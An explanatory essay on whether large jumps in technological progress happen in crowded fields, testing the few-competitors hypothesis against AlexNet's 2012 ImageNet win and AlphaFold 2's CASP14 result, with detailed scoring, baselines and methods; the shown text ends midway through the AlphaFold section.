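# Large jumps in crowded machine learning contests: ImageNet 2012, CASP14 and the few-competitors hypothesis

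## The hypothesis and the two contests

The few-competitors hypothesis is that large jumps on a measure of technological progress are more likely when few teams are working to improve it. When many teams compete, they make the intermediate improvements, so the record rises in small steps. AI forecasters care about the hypothesis because many people work on AI, and much depends on whether its abilities arrive gradually or suddenly.

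Two contests in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, seem to contradict the few-competitors hypothesis. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a program now known as AlexNet in ImageNet, a yearly image recognition contest, and cut the best error rate by more than a third. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from the company DeepMind, far outscored every other group in CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. Both programs are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs match the known answers for a large set of examples.

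The usual measure of a jump comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which a research group surveyed past technologies for clues about AI. The group extends the earlier rate of progress forward and counts how many years early a new result arrived. In its example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later a new device reaches 800, which is a hundred years' worth of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. The survey excludes jumps of ten years or less and calls those of a hundred years or more "large". A change of slope, by contrast, is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, though it often accompanies a jump. In 1987 a new superconductor beat the temperature record by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record, which had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

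### Why a crowd should smooth progress

A goal that many people value draws many teams, each trying to beat the current record. Small improvements are usually easier to find than big ones. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will normally make the worse version first. With enough teams searching, one of them finds each easy improvement soon after it becomes possible. The record therefore stays close to the limit of what current knowledge and equipment allow, and even a clever newcomer can improve it only a little.

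Suppose, for illustration, that better equipment makes one more point of performance possible every month. If twenty teams work on the problem continuously, the record rises by about a point a month. If a single team returns to the problem every five years, the record stays flat for sixty months and then rises sixty points in a day, even though achievable performance improved at the same steady rate.

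The Paris Gun of 1918 is a historical example of the neglected kind. Katja Grace (2020), reporting the results of the AI Impacts survey, writes that this German artillery piece sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record she knew of was around one mile. She suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, because it carried a small payload and could not hit a target smaller than a city.

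But the argument only works if small steps are possible, and sometimes they aren't. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, a newspaper had offered a large prize and, according to Grace, many competitors were preparing to fly. The winners still crossed about four times as fast as the quickest liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but an aeroplane that can fly only halfway across an ocean sets no record for crossing it, so the record didn't reflect any of those gains until an aeroplane had the range. The argument also assumes that the teams, between them, look in the right places, but twenty teams that all search in the same place can miss as much elsewhere as one team would.

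AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an economic version of the argument (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine roughly as capable as a person across the board). If an advance promises an unusually large gain, people put more effort into reaching it, until the cost of that effort offsets much of the gain. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers stuck at 100 metres a second would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would hardly jump, though bullet speed might well do so. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect smooth progress in value for money, but much less reason to expect it in technical scores, which both contests award with no deduction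 for cost. AI Impacts offers the argument as theory and says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

### Who holds the hypothesis

AI Impacts comes close to the few-competitors hypothesis, but it considers effort rather than the number of competitors. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps are rarer in trends when "more effort is going more directly into maximizing them". One rich laboratory could supply all of that effort. Her data give the idea some indirect support. Sixteen of the trends tracked features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, which are good to have but are not the main point of the activity. Those trends had an average of 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. This is roughly what we would expect if jumps happen where people are not trying hard to improve the measure. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers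 chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, sorted them loosely, and did not count the teams behind each one.

Christiano's version of the hypothesis depends on how many people are trying. He debated it in writing in November 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI to advance far more abruptly than Christiano does. Christiano reduced his position to two claims. First, when a bunch of people are trying and making slow, steady progress, he is surprised to see giant jumps and does not expect most of the progress to come from them. Second, when a domain is worth a lot of money, a bunch of people will generally be trying. He called these "claims about what is typically true" and said they do not always hold.

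Christiano's hypothesis allows more exceptions than the label "few-competitors" suggests. It assumes slow, steady progress beforehand as well as many competitors, so a field that was already moving fast or erratically falls partly outside it. It also allows jumps in a crowded field as long as they do not make up most of the field's progress. Christiano uses his claim about money to extend the conclusion to advanced AI, on which he expects people to spend enormous sums. A jump in a crowded contest is evidence against his claim about crowds but does not affect his claim about money.

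Christiano applied these ideas in an argument with Yudkowsky over EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought that so large a gain over earlier programs, if it was real, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Christiano replied that how surprising a jump is depends on how fast progress had been before, how many people had worked on the measure, and how directly they had aimed at it. Researchers had been using this benchmark for about two years, progress on it had been quick throughout, and DeepMind's earlier program MuZero had not been designed to learn from so little play. If DeepMind had put in as much effort as the newcomers and failed to make significant progress, Christiano would have given a new project of similar size a 10 to 20 percent chance of a big advance, which would make any one such advance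 unlikely but an occasional one normal.

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano spent too little time naming specific possibilities and explaining whether they fitted his scheme. The complaint has some merit, because it is easy to decide after a jump that few people had really been trying. Christiano did eventually give a rough ranking. From least to most crowded, he listed EfficientZero's area of research, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021, and computer vision in 2021. He considered anything close to world-changing AI far more crowded than all of these. Computer vision two years after AlexNet is therefore in the middle of his list. He made the list nine years after AlexNet, so it cannot count as a prediction about that contest.

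### Two claims that people confuse with it

A related claim is that jumps follow sudden increases in spending, and nuclear weapons are the standard example. Grace notes that over about a thousand years explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and that the first atomic bombs had around 4,500 times its power. She lists the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, among the features that might explain the jump. That was presumably a sharp rise over earlier spending on explosives research. However, spending and competition can vary separately. A government can spend heavily on a field with only one team, and a sudden increase in funding can let one team in a crowded field leap ahead. The Manhattan Project combined heavy spending with very few rivals, so it fits both this claim and the few-competitors hypothesis and doesn't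 help us choose between them.

The few-competitors hypothesis also differs from the belief that progress is always smooth. Popular accounts can suggest this stronger belief. For example, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives "this is how everything always works" as one of Christiano's reasons. Taken literally, that is false. Grace counts ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Jumps of that size account for about 14 percent of all the progress in the trends her group studied, though the figure is high because of how the group chose the trends. The few-competitors hypothesis is compatible with such jumps. It concerns where they occur, so many jumps in crowded fields would count against it.

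### ImageNet

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, or ImageNet contest, ran every year from 2010. Its organisers describe it in a paper of the same name (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In the part that made it famous, a program had to name what was in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Many of the categories were narrow, and from 2012 they included 120 breeds of dog.

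Every team trained its program on the same public collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The organisers then released another 100,000 photographs (150,000 in the first year) without their labels. The teams ran their programs on these, sent the answers to a server, and learned their scores when the competition closed. Because the labels stayed hidden, nobody could adjust a program to fit them. After each round the organisers invited the teams to a workshop to share what they had learned, so every team could use one year's good ideas in the next.

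The score needs a little explanation, because each photograph carries only one official label and may show several things. A picture with the label "strawberry" might contain an apple as well, and a program that answers "apple" has not really made a mistake. The organisers therefore let a program give five answers for each photograph and count it as correct if the official label is among them. Top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five matches:

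top-5 error = images with no match among the five answers ÷ all test images

A program that misses on 20,000 of the 100,000 test photographs has a top-5 error of 20 percent. One that picks five categories at random has an error of 99.5 percent. The organisers also tried counting only the first answer and penalising near misses less, such as one breed of dog for another. Both methods ranked the entries in the same order as top-5 error, so from 2012 they used top-5 error alone.

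The organisers changed 321 of the test's categories in 2011 and replaced another 90 with dog breeds in 2012, which probably made the task a bit harder. Comparisons between those years are therefore reliable enough only for large differences.

ImageNet looks like a hard case for the hypothesis because AlexNet won by a wide margin even though capable laboratories had already competed for two rounds on the same kind of data, under the same scoring measure. They could also see each other's methods. It is less clear how crowded the contest was. Russakovsky and colleagues list eleven teams in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012, but the entrants belonged to a wider field that had held a similar yearly contest, PASCAL VOC, since 2005.

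### CASP

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but finding the shape takes laboratory work, such as firing X-rays through a crystal of the protein. CASP tests whether a computer can predict the shape from the order without that laboratory work.

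CASP is a blind test. As Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) explain in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just found or will soon find, but have not yet made public. They send out the amino acid sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to return their predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental shapes, and the organisers publish all the predictions and analyses. In the 2020 round, CASP14, 97 groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods and submitted more than 67,000 predictions. Those totals cover six categories, so not every group was competing in the main one, predicting the shapes of single proteins.

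The main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. It runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted backbone of the protein matches the real one. The assessors' software lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and looks at a single carbon atom in each amino acid. It finds the largest share of those atoms that it can bring within a set distance of their true positions. It does this for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and GDT_TS is the average of the four shares, as *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* sets out:

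GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

Here P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If a protein has 200 amino acids, and 100 of the atoms fall within 1 ångström, 140 within 2, 170 within 4 and 190 within 8, then the percentages are 50, 70, 85 and 95. The score is their average, 75.

GDT_TS is less sensitive to one badly placed stretch than a simpler measure, the typical distance between predicted and true positions. If nine tenths of a chain is nearly perfect and the last tenth is far out of place, the typical distance is large, but GDT_TS is still about 90. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, a score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. A score around 90 is about as good as anyone could expect, because the experiments also contain errors and a perfect 100 is very unlikely.

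The assessors also sort the targets by difficulty. Many proteins have relatives whose shapes are already known, which a program can use as templates. Targets in the hardest class, free modelling, have no detectable resemblance to any known structure.

CASP looks even harder to reconcile with the few-competitors hypothesis than ImageNet does, because dozens of groups had been working publicly on the same problem for about 25 years when one of them finished far ahead of the rest.

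## ImageNet 2012: what AlexNet did and how large the jump was

By 2012 the leading teams in the ImageNet contest were using much the same method to recognise images. AlexNet used a different one and won so clearly that almost all entrants adopted its approach within two years. The size of the jump is hard to estimate because the contest had run only twice before. Depending on the baseline and scale used, AlexNet was about three to seventeen years ahead of the earlier trend.

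### How the other teams recognised images

The University of Oxford's entry was typical of the standard method, judging by the summaries that teams wrote for ImageNet's 2012 results page. The program first took many small patches of several sizes from the photograph and described each patch in numbers. Some numbers summarised the patch's colours. Others came from SIFT, a formula that records the directions in which brightness changes across a patch and so captures its edges and corners.

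A photograph yields many of these descriptions, so the program condensed them into one long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector. The Oxford team had worked out 1,024 typical kinds of patch beforehand. For each kind, the Fisher vector records how the patches in a new photograph differ from the typical one, both on average and in their spread. This produced about 135,000 numbers for the edges and about the same number for the colours.

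Finally, a linear classifier turned the numbers into guesses. For each of the 1,000 categories, the program had learned a weight for each number, and the category's score was the weighted sum of the numbers. The five highest-scoring categories were the program's guesses.

Only this final stage learned from the labels. People had designed the patch descriptions by hand, and more labelled photographs couldn't improve them. All five of AlexNet's rivals in 2012 used Fisher vectors. They differed mainly in which descriptions they fed in, how they trained the classifier and how they combined the scores. Such changes often reduced the error only slightly. The four versions submitted by the University of Tokyo's team, which entered as ISI, had errors between 26.2 and 27.0 percent. Longer vectors helped more. A joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA had an error of 33.4 percent with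 its shorter vectors and 27.1 percent with vectors about sixteen times as long, though it also changed how it combined the edge and colour scores.

### What AlexNet did instead

AlexNet, entered in the contest as SuperVision, learned its features directly from the colours of the pixels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; first published in 2012) describes a network with about 60 million adjustable weights and eight layers, the first five of which are convolutional.

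A convolutional layer contains filters, which are small grids of weights. The network places a filter over one part of the image, multiplies each number there by the matching weight, and adds up the results. A high total means this part of the image resembles the filter's pattern. The network repeats this with the same weights at regular intervals across the image, so a filter for vertical edges can find them anywhere. Because it reuses the weights, the network needs far fewer of them than one with separate weights for every position, and it is easier to train.

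AlexNet's first layer applied 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, to a picture 224 pixels square. Training turned these filters into detectors for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour. People had previously built some of these detectors by hand. The next four layers had 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, which worked on the outputs of earlier layers and so could respond to combinations of simpler patterns. After three of the five layers, the network kept only the highest output in each small neighbourhood. This step, called pooling, shrinks the data and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less.

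Every unit in the last three layers receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The final layer has 1,000 units, one for each category, and the network converts their outputs into probabilities. The five convolutional layers contain only about 2.3 million of the 60 million weights, and most of the rest are in the layer right after them.

Convolutional networks were not new in 2012, but training one this large was slow. Most networks of the time used units that squeezed their output into a narrow range, along a curve that goes almost flat for large inputs. Where the curve is flat, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so training makes little headway. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

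f(x) = max(0, x)

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a smaller network on a simpler set of images, and it reached a 25 percent training error six times as fast with rectified linear units as with the older kind of unit. They write that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet using the older units.

The network's size also made it prone to overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training photographs that don't carry over to new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues countered this with data augmentation, which means making extra training examples by altering existing ones. They cut random 224-pixel squares out of pictures 256 pixels wide and flipped some left to right. This multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the new examples were very similar to one another. They also varied the colour and brightness.

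AlexNet also used dropout to reduce overfitting. At each training step, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the later layers. A unit could not depend on particular other units, so training favoured features that were useful in combination with many different units.

### Which parts mattered

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much several of these parts reduced error, usually by comparing networks with and without them. The table gives each reduction.

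| Part of AlexNet | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Averaging the predictions of five networks | 1.8 points of top-5 error |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test image | 1.3 points of top-5 error |
| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.2 points of top-5 error |
| Scaling down a unit's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly | 1.2 points of top-5 error |
| Letting the pooling neighbourhoods overlap | 0.3 points of top-5 error |
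| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 points of first-guess error |
| Varying colour and brightness in training | over 1 point of first-guess error |
| Rectified linear units | training several times faster; no error figure |
| Random crops and mirror images | substantial overfitting without them; no error figure |
| Dropout | substantial overfitting without it; no error figure |

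No component whose effect on top-5 error was measured accounts for more than two percentage points, and AlexNet beat the 2012 runner-up by almost ten. Most of the lead presumably came from training a large network to learn all its features from over a million labelled photographs. Rectified linear units, dropout and data augmentation probably mattered more than the table shows, because they made it possible to train a network of that size. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that without the random crops they would have had to use much smaller networks.

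The measurements also suggest that a smaller improvement on the record was possible. On the photographs from the 2010 contest, a single full AlexNet network had a top-5 error of 17.0 percent. A weaker version might have had half the filters, no normalization across neighbouring filters, no overlap in the pooling and no averaging over crops. If the effects of these four changes add up, which is a rough assumption, its error would have been about 21 percent. The best published result on those photographs was 25.7 percent, so the weaker version would still have beaten the record by nearly 5 percentage points.

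Nobody entered such a program in 2010 or 2011. ImageNet therefore differs from the first Atlantic flight, where an aeroplane with half the necessary range set no record. Defenders of the few-competitors hypothesis can't easily explain AlexNet's jump by arguing that no smaller step was possible.

### The scores

Russakovsky and colleagues list every team's best top-5 error from 2010 to 2014. The figures below cover only programs trained on the photographs the organisers supplied. The team counts for 2013 and 2014 include some teams that entered only other parts of the contest, such as drawing boxes around objects.

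| Year | Teams | Winner's error | Runner-up's error | Cut in the winning error since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | 33.6% | – |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | 31.0% | 9% |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | 26.2% | 36% |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | 13.0% | 29% |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 43% |

AlexNet's lead in 2012 was far too large to be luck. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test photographs many times to see how much the error rates might vary. Their 99.9 percent confidence interval was 16.0 to 16.8 percent for AlexNet and 25.7 to 26.7 percent for the runner-up. ImageNet's own analysis of the round also found AlexNet ahead of the runner-up in nearly every category, so the lead did not come from a few easy ones.

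The AlexNet paper's headline error rate is slightly lower, at 15.3 percent. Krizhevsky and colleagues got it by adding two networks that had first trained on a much larger collection of about 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories. The 16.4 percent figure is better for comparison because AlexNet's rivals didn't have that advantage.

AlexNet also beat the best published result on an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories. Krizhevsky and colleagues report a top-5 error of 40.9 percent, against 60.9 percent for the earlier result. They chose their own split between training and test photographs, but say this makes little difference. The error was about a third lower, close to the 36 percent cut in the contest.

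If AlexNet had not entered, the winning error in 2012 would have been 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the year before. Other teams were still improving. The Tokyo team cut its error from 44.6 percent in 2010 to 36.0 in 2011 and 26.2 in 2012, about nine points a year, but this only brought it nearly level with the existing record. Three of the other teams finished within a point of one another in 2012, at 26.2, 27.0 and 27.1 percent. They may have been nearing the limit of what Fisher vectors could do with the equipment of the time.

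The new dog breeds in the 2012 test may also explain part of the apparent standstill. Xerox won in 2011 with an error of 25.8 percent, and its joint team with INRIA had 27.1 percent in 2012. Yet the team reported that its new training method was about 2 percent better than the previous year's on its validation photographs, which suggests that the change in the test raised its error by a few points.

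### AI Impacts' calculation

In AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020), the group concludes that AlexNet did not bring a jump of more than ten years, the minimum for its survey. The calculation starts from the two earlier winners. Between 2010 and 2011 the best error fell from 28.2 to 25.8 percent, or 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet then took off another 9.4 points. At the earlier rate that much progress would have taken 3.9 years, and it took one:

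(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 = 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years

AI Impacts doubts that error falls in a straight line, because going from 50 percent to 49 should be easier than halving an error of 2 percent. It therefore repeats the calculation on two other scales. One is the logarithm of the error, on which equal percentage cuts count as equal progress, so that going from 20 percent to 10 is worth as much as going from 10 to 5:

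(ln 25.8 − ln 16.4) ÷ (ln 28.2 − ln 25.8) − 1 = 0.453 ÷ 0.089 − 1 ≈ 4.1 years

The other scale is the reciprocal, one divided by the error rate, which is the number of photographs a program gets through for each mistake. That number rose from 3.55 in 2010 to 3.88 in 2011, and AlexNet raised it to 6.10:

(6.10 − 3.88) ÷ (3.88 − 3.55) − 1 = 2.22 ÷ 0.33 − 1 ≈ 5.7 years

AI Impacts rounds the results to three, four and six years. AlexNet's 15.3 percent score would give 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years, also below the threshold.

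### How much the result depends on the baseline

The arithmetic is sound, but the trend behind it rests on only two points, and AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". If the 2010 winner, a team led by the company NEC, had not entered, the best error that year would have been 33.6 percent. Progress from 2010 to 2011 would then have looked three times as fast, and AlexNet's jump would have shrunk to 0.2 years on raw error, 0.7 on the logarithm and 1.5 on the reciprocal, even with no change in AlexNet's own performance.

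The ten-year threshold was also very hard to reach. To be ten years early, a program arriving one year after the previous record needed eleven years' worth of progress. On raw error that is 26.4 points, but the 2011 winner's error was only 25.8 points, so even a perfect program would have failed. AlexNet's failure on that scale is therefore uninformative.

The threshold can be reached on the other scales. A program would have needed an error of about 9.7 percent on the logarithmic scale, or about 13.3 percent on the reciprocal scale. The 2013 winner had an error of 11.7 percent, after another year of work and with AlexNet's method already public. Even if it had appeared in 2012, it would have met the threshold only on the reciprocal scale.

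The size of the jump depends on the baseline. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested AlexNet on the 2010 photographs, which avoids the changes in categories. On these, the winning top-5 error in 2010 was 28.2 percent, the best result published after that was 25.7 percent, and a single AlexNet network had 17.0 percent. Counting only the first guess, the errors were 47.1, 45.7 and 37.5 percent. The organisers had released the labels for these photographs, so a team could have tuned a program to them, but this is a minor worry because AlexNet did equally well on the hidden labels of 2012.

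A more demanding comparison is with what the other teams achieved in 2012. The best error without AlexNet fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 26.2 percent in 2012, or one point a year. AlexNet's error was 9.8 points lower, which at that rate makes it 9.8 years early on raw error. Between 2011 and 2012 alone, the rivals' best error rose slightly, and at that rate they would never have caught up. The table applies the same method to each baseline.

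| Earlier results that set the trend | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners of 2010 and 2011 (AI Impacts) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Top-5 error on the 2010 photographs | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| First-guess error on the 2010 photographs | 4.9 years | 5.6 years | 6.4 years |
| Winner of 2010 and best rival of 2012 | 9.8 years | 12.7 years | 16.9 years |

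The comparison with the 2012 rivals seems the most relevant to the few-competitors hypothesis, because it shows what the other competitors had achieved by the time AlexNet arrived. AI Impacts instead asks what someone in 2011 would have expected from earlier results, which is the natural question for a forecaster.

The rivals' scores also have weaknesses as a baseline. If the new dog categories made the 2012 test harder, the rivals had really improved by more than one point a year, and the figures in the table's last row are too high. The size of AlexNet's lead also depends on who entered. In the part of the contest where programs had to locate the object as well as name it, AlexNet had an error of 34.2 percent and the runner-up 50.0, a lead of almost 16 points. But the University of Amsterdam, which didn't enter that part in 2012, had reached 42.5 percent in 2011. AlexNet improved on that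 result by 8.3 points, about half its lead over the runner-up.

So AI Impacts is right that AlexNet misses the threshold under the group's own method, but the jump was still large for the contest, where none of the five other teams came close to AlexNet's result. It was small compared with the largest jumps in the group's survey, which were worth a century or more of progress.

### A jump or a change of slope

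AlexNet cut the winning error by 36 percent in 2012, compared with an earlier rate of about 9 percent a year. The jump was not isolated, since the winners cut the error by 29 percent in 2013 and 43 percent in 2014. These figures are directly comparable because the photographs and categories did not change after 2012.

On a logarithmic scale, 2012 looks like the first year of a trend five times as steep as the 2011 decline. The logarithm of the error fell by 0.09 in 2011, by 0.45 in 2012, and by an average of 0.45 a year in 2013 and 2014. On raw error, 2012 looks more like a jump, because AlexNet cut the error by 9.4 points and the next two winners cut it by about 5 points each.

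By 2014, the faster progress that followed AlexNet had lowered the error rate more than AlexNet's initial gain had. If the 2010–2011 trend of a 9 percent cut each year had continued, the error would have been about 20 percent in 2014. If AlexNet had arrived and progress had then returned to the old rate, the error would have been about 14 percent. The actual figure was 6.7 percent. On a logarithmic scale, AlexNet's arrival accounts for about a third of the progress beyond the earlier trend by 2014, and the faster improvement afterwards accounts for the rest.

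Russakovsky and colleagues' figures stop in 2014. The winning errors usually quoted for later rounds are 3.57 percent in 2015, 2.99 percent in 2016 and 2.25 percent in 2017, the contest's last year. The error fell by about 46 percent in 2015, 16 percent in 2016 and 25 percent in 2017. Krizhevsky and colleagues are more cautious about the period to 2015, writing that researchers reduced the error of deep networks by "a further factor of three". That is still about 31 percent a year, more than three times the rate before AlexNet. Fast progress lasted about four years, then slowed as little error remained. In 2014 one of the organisers' annotators, who had practised on 500 of the photographs, still got 5.1 percent of a sample wrong.

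The faster progress reflects a large increase in effort as well as AlexNet's better method. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that AlexNet's victory also changed how researchers judged programs, leading them to prefer tests with plenty of data and computing power, where deep networks do best. They reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which the computing used to train landmark programs doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. More people were also entering the contest.

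By Christiano's standard, the share of progress that comes from jumps, ImageNet is a milder exception than AlexNet's score alone suggests. AlexNet's year accounted for 44 percent of the improvement in the winning error rate between 2010 and 2014, or 31 percent if we measure by the logarithm of the error rate and 19 percent by its reciprocal. These shares depend on the end year. If we stop at 2013, AlexNet's share of the improvement in the raw error rate is 57 percent.

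### How quickly the other teams switched

The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the three previous years combined. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues had published their code, which made the method easier to copy. Of the 18 teams that entered the image classification task, nine beat AlexNet's 16.4 percent error rate and 16 beat the record from before AlexNet. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams used convolutional networks.

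Some of AlexNet's rivals cut their error rates by more than half within two years. The University of Amsterdam's team went from 29.6 percent in 2012 to 14.3 percent in 2013. Oxford's went from 27.0 to 15.2 percent over the same period, then came second in 2014 with 7.3 percent, using networks of up to 19 layers. Not every team improved as much. A University of Tokyo team that included several members of the 2012 runner-up only reached 24.4 percent in 2013. Older methods also survived in combination with convolutional networks. In 2013 Amsterdam won a new part of the contest, in which teams had to find every object in a picture, by using hand-designed colour descriptions and then adjusting the scores with a convolutional network.

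Nine teams beat AlexNet within a year of seeing it work, so a lack of skill or equipment is unlikely to be the main reason none of the earlier entrants had built something similar. They needed to know, or at least believe, that the approach would work.

The switch also changed the size of the winner's lead. In 2010 and 2011 the winner's error was 16 and 17 percent below the runner-up's, while in 2012 AlexNet's was 37 percent below. In 2013 and 2014, with many more teams working on the same approach, the lead was only 9 percent each year. The few-competitors hypothesis would predict such narrow leads in a crowded field, although the record error was still falling much faster than it had before AlexNet.

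## CASP14: what AlphaFold 2 did and how large the jump was

AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the proteins in CASP14 about as accurately as an experiment would have, and no other group came close. CASP had a much longer record by 2020 than ImageNet had in 2012, but the size of the jump still depends on the baseline, because the best scores before CASP14 had been flat for about ten years and then climbed quickly. In GDT_TS points, AlphaFold 2 was about two to five years ahead of the trend in winning scores, and at least five years ahead of its rivals.

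### From a sequence to a shape

The first AlphaFold, which won in 2018, worked in two stages. A convolutional network estimated the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate program then looked for a shape that fitted them. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, a new design in which one network does the whole job.

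The program starts by searching databases for sequences related to the target. It lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. Related proteins usually have similar shapes even when many of their amino acids differ. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often goes with a compensating mutation at the other, so columns that vary together probably belong to positions that are close in space. The program also looks for known structures of related proteins to use as templates.

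From then on the network works with two tables of numbers, a sequence table and a pair table. The pair table has a row and a column for every position in the chain, so a protein of 300 amino acids needs 90,000 entries. The network passes both tables through 48 blocks, and every block uses each table to improve the other.

Each block updates the pair table by multiplying the sequence table's numbers for two positions within each sequence, then summing the products over all the sequences. Earlier programs usually reduced the sequences to statistics about pairs of positions once, at the start. AlphaFold 2 repeats this step in every block, using a sequence table that the previous blocks have improved.

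Information travels back to the sequence table through attention, a method by which each position collects information from the others and gives some of them more weight. In simplified form, the weight that position i gives to position j is

w(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) ÷ √c + b(i, j)) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all positions j

Here q(i) and k(j) are lists of c numbers that the network calculates from the entries for the two positions, and their product is large when the lists match. The extra term b(i, j) comes from the pair table, so the network can use it to make two positions exchange more information if the table indicates that they are close together.

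The entries of the pair table also have to be consistent with one another. If one amino acid is 5 ångströms from a second, and the second is 6 ångströms from a third, the first and third can't be more than 11 ångströms apart. Each block passes information between pairs that share an amino acid, so the network can learn during training to make its estimates consistent, although it does not enforce this rule.

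The structure module then produces the coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates them in eight rounds. Its form of attention takes account of where the pieces are and gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated. At this stage the module ignores the links between neighbours in the chain, so it can adjust one part without moving the rest. It also works out the positions of the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone. The network also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

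The network then runs three more times, each time taking its previous results as input, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To see how the predicted shape changed along the way, they trained extra structure modules that could turn the tables into a shape after every block. The network had the right shape for one transport protein within the first few layers, but for ORF8, a coronavirus protein with few known relatives, it kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end.

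Training adjusts the weights in every part of AlphaFold 2's network together, including the parts that process related sequences. The main measure of error is calculated by aligning the predicted and true structures on one amino acid, measuring how far each atom is from its true position, and repeating this for every amino acid, with a cap on large errors. The first AlphaFold was trained only to estimate distances and angles, which might not fit together in any real shape.

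The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Jumper and colleagues also used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of known structures and confident predictions. They also trained the network to fill in amino acids that were hidden or changed in the sequence table.

AlphaFold 2's training structures all dated from before May 2018, and nearly all of them were available to the groups that entered CASP that year. New experimental structures therefore can't explain much of the improvement between 2018 and 2020, although AlphaFold 2 used newer templates and some newer sequence databases.

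### Removing parts of the system

Jumper and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold 2 with parts missing and concluded that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. The network exchanges information within the pair table in two ways, one based on attention and the other on multiplication. Versions with only one of these still produced accurate structures, but versions with both did better. Training on the network's own confident predictions also helped considerably. A final clean-up, which used the physics of atomic forces to remove impossible contacts between atoms, made no difference to GDT_TS.

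AlphaFold 2's accuracy also depended on its data. Removing one large database of sequences, many of them from soil and sea microbes, lowered GDT_TS by 0.4 points on average. Removing a second lowered it by 0.7 points, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Scores for most proteins hardly changed in these tests, but a few changed by more than 20 points. The network needs around 30 related sequences to be reliable, and gains little from having more than about 100. Both databases were public and several other CASP teams used the first, so neither gave DeepMind an exclusive advantage.

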